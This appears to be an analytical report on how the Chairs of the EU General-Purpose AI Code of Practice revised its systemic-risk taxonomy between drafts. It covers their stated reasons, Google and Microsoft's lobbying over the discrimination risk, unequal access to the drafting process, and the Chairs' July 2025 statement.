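The Chairs gave a specific public reason for only one of the seven most important changes to the taxonomy and its use, the removal of discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess. Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. Two other changes match requests from respondents. For the remaining four, the Chairs stated a general aim, commented on a related point or gave no explanation.

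The Chairs' stated reasons are the best evidence of why they made a change, though those reasons may be incomplete. A request followed by a matching change is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents often made opposite requests. CDT Europe had asked the Chairs to broaden the discrimination risk on the list, while Brundage and Ball had asked them to remove it, so almost anything the Chairs did next would have matched someone's request. Where there is neither a stated reason nor a request, the date of a change is not evidence of the motive.

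| Change | What the Chairs said | Known request that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" dropped from the headings (December 2024) | Nothing about the word, but they noted that capabilities are not risks in themselves | None | Unexplained, though the note suggests a reason |
| Tiers moved from sources to risks (December 2024) | They wanted to clarify the role of tiers and follow risk management standards | None | Reason stated in general terms |
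| Lawlessness added (December 2024) | Nothing | None | Unexplained |
| Automated AI research moved from risks to capabilities (December 2024) | Nothing | Hugging Face called it at best a "risk factor" | Matching request |
| Discrimination removed from the compulsory risks (March 2025) | They kept only risks specific to high-impact capabilities and thought other laws dealt better with the rest | Google and Microsoft | Stated reason and matching request |
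| Entries on fundamental rights added to the sources (July 2025) | Nothing | Civil society groups and the Act's negotiators wanted more on rights | Request partly met |
| Third category renamed in every version | Nothing | None | Unexplained |

The Chairs may not have needed Hugging Face's advice on automated research, because the first draft's own definitions led to the same answer.

The July entry on capabilities that could infringe fundamental rights fits CDT's argument that high-impact capabilities can create risks to rights, but no published note confirms the connection.

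### How the Chairs worked

According to Caroli's analysis for CSIS, the AI Office initially leaned towards a closed process but opened it up after public and political pressure.

The Chairs would have had to read about 17 submissions a day to get through all those on the first draft in the three weeks before the second came out in December 2024, while also rewriting the Code. The European Commission records that they also presented their work to the AI Board on 10 December and to a European Parliament working group on 11 December. Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* reports that Brando Benifei, the working group's co-chair, told a parliamentary committee on 12 December, a week before the second draft came out, that certain measures needed to be "clarified and strengthened".

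The Chairs warned that they might not yet have reached text they left unchanged. They also wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that feedback they had adopted might not survive to the final Code. For example, they dropped the ability to recognise tests from the list in December and restored it in March. An edit in one draft is therefore poor evidence that the Chairs had reached a settled view.

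### What records are public

The survey responses are confidential, so the public has mostly totals. The AI Office counted more than 1,600 "feedback responses" across all three drafts in a closing message reproduced by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. If the Office counted the way the Chairs had for the first two drafts, more than 900 of these were about the third. The Chairs published no notes on how they used the responses to the third draft.

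Participants were supposed to see more than the public. The plenary heard a summary of the working group meetings on the first draft, and the Commission promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all plenary participants. Sources quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access* said participants had still not received these minutes by the end of April 2025. The investigation is by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

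In the last round, the European Commission scheduled the summary plenary for 28 March 2025, two days before written comments on the third draft were due. Participants who used the full comment period could not have expected the plenary to take their comments into account.

The Commission was more open with a later code, on labelling AI-generated content, for which it published minutes and a list of participants, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). Similar minutes of the provider workshops would be the most useful missing evidence about the taxonomy, because they might show which companies raised which entries and how the Chairs responded.

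The Chairs' own notes in the second and third drafts are therefore the main public record of their reasons. In December they said that communicating their "motivations and reasoning" clearly was a central priority. They explained their reasoning fairly well for the compulsory risks, but much less well for the sources.

### Unequal access

Model providers had their own workshops with the Chairs in every drafting round. The Commission's timetable shows a fourth set of these workshops in the week of 24 March 2025. Civil society organisations had their first dedicated workshop that week, which they had long asked for. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

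The investigation, carried out with the German group LobbyControl, draws on lobby papers and on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. It found that fifteen of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops, nearly half, were US companies. About 350 other organisations could take part only in the working groups and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on each other's, but could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions. Participants could apply to speak, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

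This format probably discouraged detailed work on the taxonomy. A question about whether scalability is a capability would have had little chance of winning a vote among hundreds of people, many of whom had come to talk about copyright. A company could raise the same point directly in a workshop.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did in number of participants, but not in access to the Chairs.

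The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim seems inconsistent with the Commission's timetable. The Commission had given a better defence in October 2024, when it explained that providers had workshops because they were the main addressees of the Code. It makes sense to ask providers whether a testing procedure can work, because they will run the tests, but their role is a weaker reason to give them extra time on which harms to society should count.

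The Chairs wrote in both later drafts that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they also stressed that the AI Office had chosen them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests.

The investigators raised a separate concern about Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members. Sources told the investigators that the consultants would review or summarise written comments for the drafting. This role matters because a summary can unintentionally obscure an argument, but the investigators did not report a distorted summary. Christoph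 Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Euronews (2025) reported that in June the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

### Did Google and Microsoft get discrimination removed?

The most specific evidence of lobbying on the taxonomy concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft each sent confidential papers to member states arguing, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two companies had coordinated and that they "got their way" when the Chairs moved discrimination in March.

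The identical wording makes some coordination likely, perhaps through a trade association. It is less certain that the papers caused the change, because they were addressed to member states and the investigators did not trace them from there to the Chairs. However, the companies could have made the same request in a workshop.

Industry and the Chairs also used similar arguments. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for a taxonomy limited to risks that providers can "effectively" mitigate "at the model level". It treats the December draft as the latest one, so it was probably written before the third draft. *Civil society's urgent warning* reports that the Chairs defended the third draft on the similar ground that risks to rights arise more clearly in the systems built on a model. The Chairs may have taken this argument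 from industry or already held the view.

The Chairs went against some of providers' requests. The same industry paper objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments, yet CDT found that the Chairs had strengthened the requirement for outside assessment in the third draft. The Chairs also refused Hugging Face's later request to make three more risks optional. On the public evidence, the companies asked for the discrimination risk to be removed and benefited from its removal, and their request may have influenced the Chairs. It is unknown whether the Chairs would have removed it anyway.

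### The last round, from April to July 2025

The Chairs published no further draft after March. In an email to stakeholders that Kroet saw, the AI Office said only that it expected to publish the text "ahead of August 2025".

Political pressure grew during these months. The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, which the Commission confirmed receiving. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Bloomberg reported that the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission's priorities had also moved towards competitiveness. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, pointed to an April action plan that promised to cut red tape, and described the Code's political situation as challenging.

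The Commission also needed companies to sign. Euronews (2025) reported in May that the Commission planned to assess their intentions before deciding what to do with the Code. A voluntary code has little practical effect if the main developers refuse to sign it, so large providers had bargaining power that no civil society group had. Meta had said in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

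*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 30 June 2025) made the most serious allegation about this period, that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until he retired that year, so he may well have had good sources, but the article is an opinion piece and does not name the companies.

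STM, a publishers' association, supports part of this account. In *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, it wrote that the AI Office had dealt bilaterally with model providers to secure their support, while key elements remained undisclosed. Its main concern was copyright. Experts from the working groups also told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less transparent from about the time of the third draft. Torchio and Goodger still judged that the Commission had mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully.

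These accounts make it plausible that providers influenced the final text, but none mentions the list of sources. The Chairs removed no entries from the list after March, and providers had no obvious reason to request the one wholly new entry, on fundamental rights. The duties attached to the list did become looser, because signatories no longer have to include the sources in their risk scenarios. That suits providers, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

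### What the Chairs said about the final text

The nine Chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter published a joint statement alongside it on 10 July 2025. Zacherl (2025) reproduces the statement and the Code on *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs. The Chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and had faced "challenging legal constraints", but did not say what these were or which passages they affected. Most of the statement is advice to the Commission on matters such as staffing, updates to the Code and protection for whistleblowers.

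In one passage that does bear on the taxonomy, the Chairs wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They wanted the Commission to say in its enforcement priorities that the obligations covered only such risks. The Act's negotiators had told the Commission in March that this reading was wrong, so the Chairs had heard the objection and kept their view.

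In July they used the point to argue that the rules should apply to few companies, not to explain their treatment of discrimination. But they had given the same reading of the law as a reason in March. That makes it more likely that the reason was sincere, and it helps explain why the number of compulsory risks stayed at four. This reading of the law does not explain why lawlessness is on the list of sources or why the third category has its present heading.
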